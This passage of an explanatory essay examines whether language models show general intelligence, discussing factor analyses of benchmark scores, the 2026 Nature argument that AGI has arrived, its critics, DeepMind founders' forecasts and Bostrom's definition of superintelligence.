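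In 2025 the research group Epoch AI analysed a larger and newer set of benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. A single dimension captured about half the variation in scores, and all the benchmarks counted positively towards it. A second, much weaker dimension combined good results on agent tasks with bad results on vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this as a description of Anthropic's Claude models. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that Claude models still did better at software engineering than their general score predicted, though the newest had nearly caught up in mathematics.

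### Why a common factor doesn't settle the question

A correlation across models describes how models differ from each other, not how any one of them works. Large houses tend to have more bedrooms, bathrooms and windows than small ones, so a statistician could extract a strong general factor from a list of houses. That factor would mostly be size, and no single mechanism inside a house produces both its windows and its bathrooms.

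Language models also differ greatly in size and in how much text they trained on. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for scale, a problem that has no equivalent in human populations. The number of parameters can't fully explain the general factor, since the two correlated at only 0.54 in Ilić and Gignac's data, which corresponds to less than a third of the variation. But two models with the same number of parameters can differ widely in the amount and quality of their training data.

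Release dates cause a similar problem, because newer models tend to be better at everything. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed the 19 models with scores on all five of his chosen benchmarks and found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation. It still accounted for 77% after he removed the trend over time, so release date explains only part of the pattern. However, removing the trend doesn't remove differences in size between models released at the same time. He also found signs of a second factor after reasoning models arrived, but only four models were available for that comparison.

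Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same correlations. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and anything that improves that ability improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, developers work on many unrelated abilities at once because their customers want all of them. A company with a bigger budget would then have a better model across the board, and the models' scores would show a strong common factor even though no single ability underlies them.

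The Claude pattern is mild evidence for the contingent world, because heavy investment in programming didn't bring equal gains in mathematics. Olmo 3 improved on HumanEval after training on different programming exercises, which is mild evidence of transfer, though only between similar tasks. Experiments like the one on Olmo 3 are more useful than further correlations, because researchers change one thing in one model and check what else improves.

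In the statistical sense, a general factor covers the weak members of a population as well as the strong ones. For this reason, Gilles Gignac and a co-author have proposed treating AGI as the pattern of correlations itself, which could be present at every level of performance. A model that barely beats guessing could then have a measurable amount of AGI, a consequence few people would accept as an answer to the original question. Krakauer's analysis puts GPT-4 at 58 on a scale where the weakest of his 19 models has 0 and the strongest has 100. This score only ranks GPT-4 against other models, so it can't be used to determine whether any of them is generally intelligent.

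### The argument that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They reason that people are the standard example of general intelligence and no individual person is good at everything, so a fair test for a machine can't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a human way of thinking. It also can't require superintelligence, which the lead author, Eddy Keming Chen, thinks people often confuse with general intelligence.

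What they do require is breadth across several domains and strong performance within them. They have no single decisive test. Instead, they describe three tiers of evidence, which an account by Erika Johnson of the university sets out:

| Tier | Evidence | Do current models meet it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
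| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required, since few people meet it |

The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, checks whether a machine can pass as human in a written conversation. In a 2025 study, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time.

The argument is about the models of early 2026, and it is much weaker for GPT-4. GPT-4 could hold a conversation and write competently, so it reached the first tier, but it did not reach the second. It scored 30 out of 150 on a mathematics contest for school pupils, which is far below the standard of an olympiad gold medal.

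Chen and colleagues also answer several objections. They respond to the complaint that models invent facts by noting that people have false memories too. They answer the objection that models need far more examples than a child by comparing two chess masters who play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that strength and the other took one. They compare a model that acts only on request to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions but pursued no aims of its own. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

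The reply about chess works only if intelligence means what a system can do now. Under Chollet's definition, the player who needed one year is more intelligent. So this disagreement is about the definition of intelligence, and further tests of the models could not resolve it.

### Replies to the *Nature* article

Some critics thought the article changed its definition along the way. It begins with a common informal one, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, found it puzzling that the article then dismissed the demand for motor skills as biased towards humans, because its own starting definition was about what humans can do. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The criticism is fair, because doing almost all the cognitive tasks people can do is a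 much higher standard than performing strongly in several domains, and the article's evidence supports the lower standard better.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher, raised an old objection to any test based on behaviour. A table that listed a sensible reply to every possible message would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. The table couldn't exist in practice, because with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{400}$ possible messages of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin uses the example to argue that behaviour alone can't *define* intelligence. When we infer that another person is intelligent, we also rely on knowing that they have a brain like ours and aren't reading the answers from a phone.

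This is correct, and it explains why an exam result is better evidence about a law student than about GPT-4. Maudlin goes further and takes language models as proof that an unintelligent system of practical size can give mostly good answers. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. If we should use everything we know about how a system works, we should also use researchers' finding that the networks contain both stored facts and procedures that work on new inputs, whereas the table contains only stored answers.

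In a related argument, Quattrociocchi and colleagues use experiments to argue that correct answers alone don't show flexible reasoning. Psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs of people, and the birds could then sort new photographs correctly, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about people. People and language models often agreed when judging the reliability of news sources. But when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently.

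That difference matters in practice, because someone who relies on a judgement needs to know when it is a guess. The same reply is less convincing about originality. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe the AI solutions to Erdős problems as rapid searches through existing techniques, and say the problems were sometimes just obscure. This is true of many of the early solutions but not of the unit distance proof. They are more convincing when they say that models still depend on people to set and check much of their work.

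*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticizes functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. A functionalist can accept that a machine thinks if the right processes occur in it. Test results will not persuade people who reject functionalism that a machine thinks, even if they accept the results.

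### Mitchell, Hassabis and Legg

Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis found in experiments that GPT-4 lost accuracy on analogies when the alphabet was altered. Mitchell doubts that anyone can yet measure general intelligence in AI. In an August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works through mechanisms unlike human ones. She wants AI researchers to adapt the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, who can't explain their own thinking. Like Kambhampati, she cites the horse that seemed to do arithmetic as a warning against inferring ability from correct answers alone.

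Mitchell denies that models think or reason as humans do, but she doesn't deny that they are intelligent, since an alien intelligence is still an intelligence. Chen and colleagues agree with her that a machine's mind need not resemble ours, but they disagree with her about what evidence is enough. They think that success across many demanding tasks is enough, as it would be for a person, while she thinks that tests designed for people can mislead when the test-taker is so different.

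In late 2026, two founders of DeepMind still placed AGI in the future. One of them, Demis Hassabis, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal reported in October that he expected such a system within two to three years. It also reported that he had proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Nearly every physicist would fail that test, so it is closer to the superhuman tier of the *Nature* article than to ordinary human ability. Its great advantage over most tests is that the training data could not contain the answer.

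Shane Legg uses a lower standard, "minimal AGI", for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can. According to Digg, he said in November that the chance of reaching it before 2028 was over 50%, and provisionally estimated it at 65%. Legg therefore disagrees with the *Nature* article about the present, although both measure machines against ordinary people. The most likely reason is that language models have wider gaps in their abilities than a typical person, who may be unable to draw but can learn a colleague's name and remember it the next week.

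### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in a 2014 book as an intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest. In an earlier paper, he included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those domains. *From AGI to ASI* uses a stricter definition, a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

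GPT-4 was far from generally intelligent or superintelligent. It beat most bar exam candidates but scored 2 out of 5 in AP English Literature, and it couldn't reliably multiply three-digit numbers, which a twelve-year-old can do on paper. OpenAI's technical report described it as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", and even the "Sparks" paper claimed only an early and incomplete form of general intelligence.

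The case against the current models takes more care because they exceed experts in some fields. OpenAI's model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more planning tasks than a prize-winning program built for them. But current models still make mistakes on easy problems. GPT-6.2 failed 1.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which take a person about half a minute each, and 4.2% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

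A few mistakes like these wouldn't rule out superintelligence. People make careless mistakes in subjects they have mastered, and a system far better than any human in a field could still get an easy question wrong now and then. The number of fields in which a model is better than people at all matters more than these occasional mistakes.

Bostrom's phrase "virtually all" makes superintelligence depend on a system's weaker fields. Suppose the best human expert scores 100 in each of ten fields, and a model scores 300 in four of them and 60 in the other six. Its average is 156, well above the experts' 100, but they still beat it in six fields. Bostrom's own example is a chess program that is superhuman at chess but isn't a superintelligence. Adding mathematics, programming and a dozen other subjects makes a system far more useful and general, but it doesn't meet the definition while experts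 remain better in many other fields.

Models still depend on people to choose most of the questions they work on. Litt thought that the famous problems in his part of mathematics would need new theory. The leading models also have not shown that they can learn from months of experience in a job, as any competent employee does.

Unsolved problems can also exaggerate how well models compare with people. A model that solves any problem on such a list has done something no human has, but the list leaves out everything that humans have solved. GPT-6 Astra's 5 solutions out of 68 are a remarkable achievement, but it could still be worse than a good mathematician at much of what mathematicians do, such as deciding which problems belong on the list.
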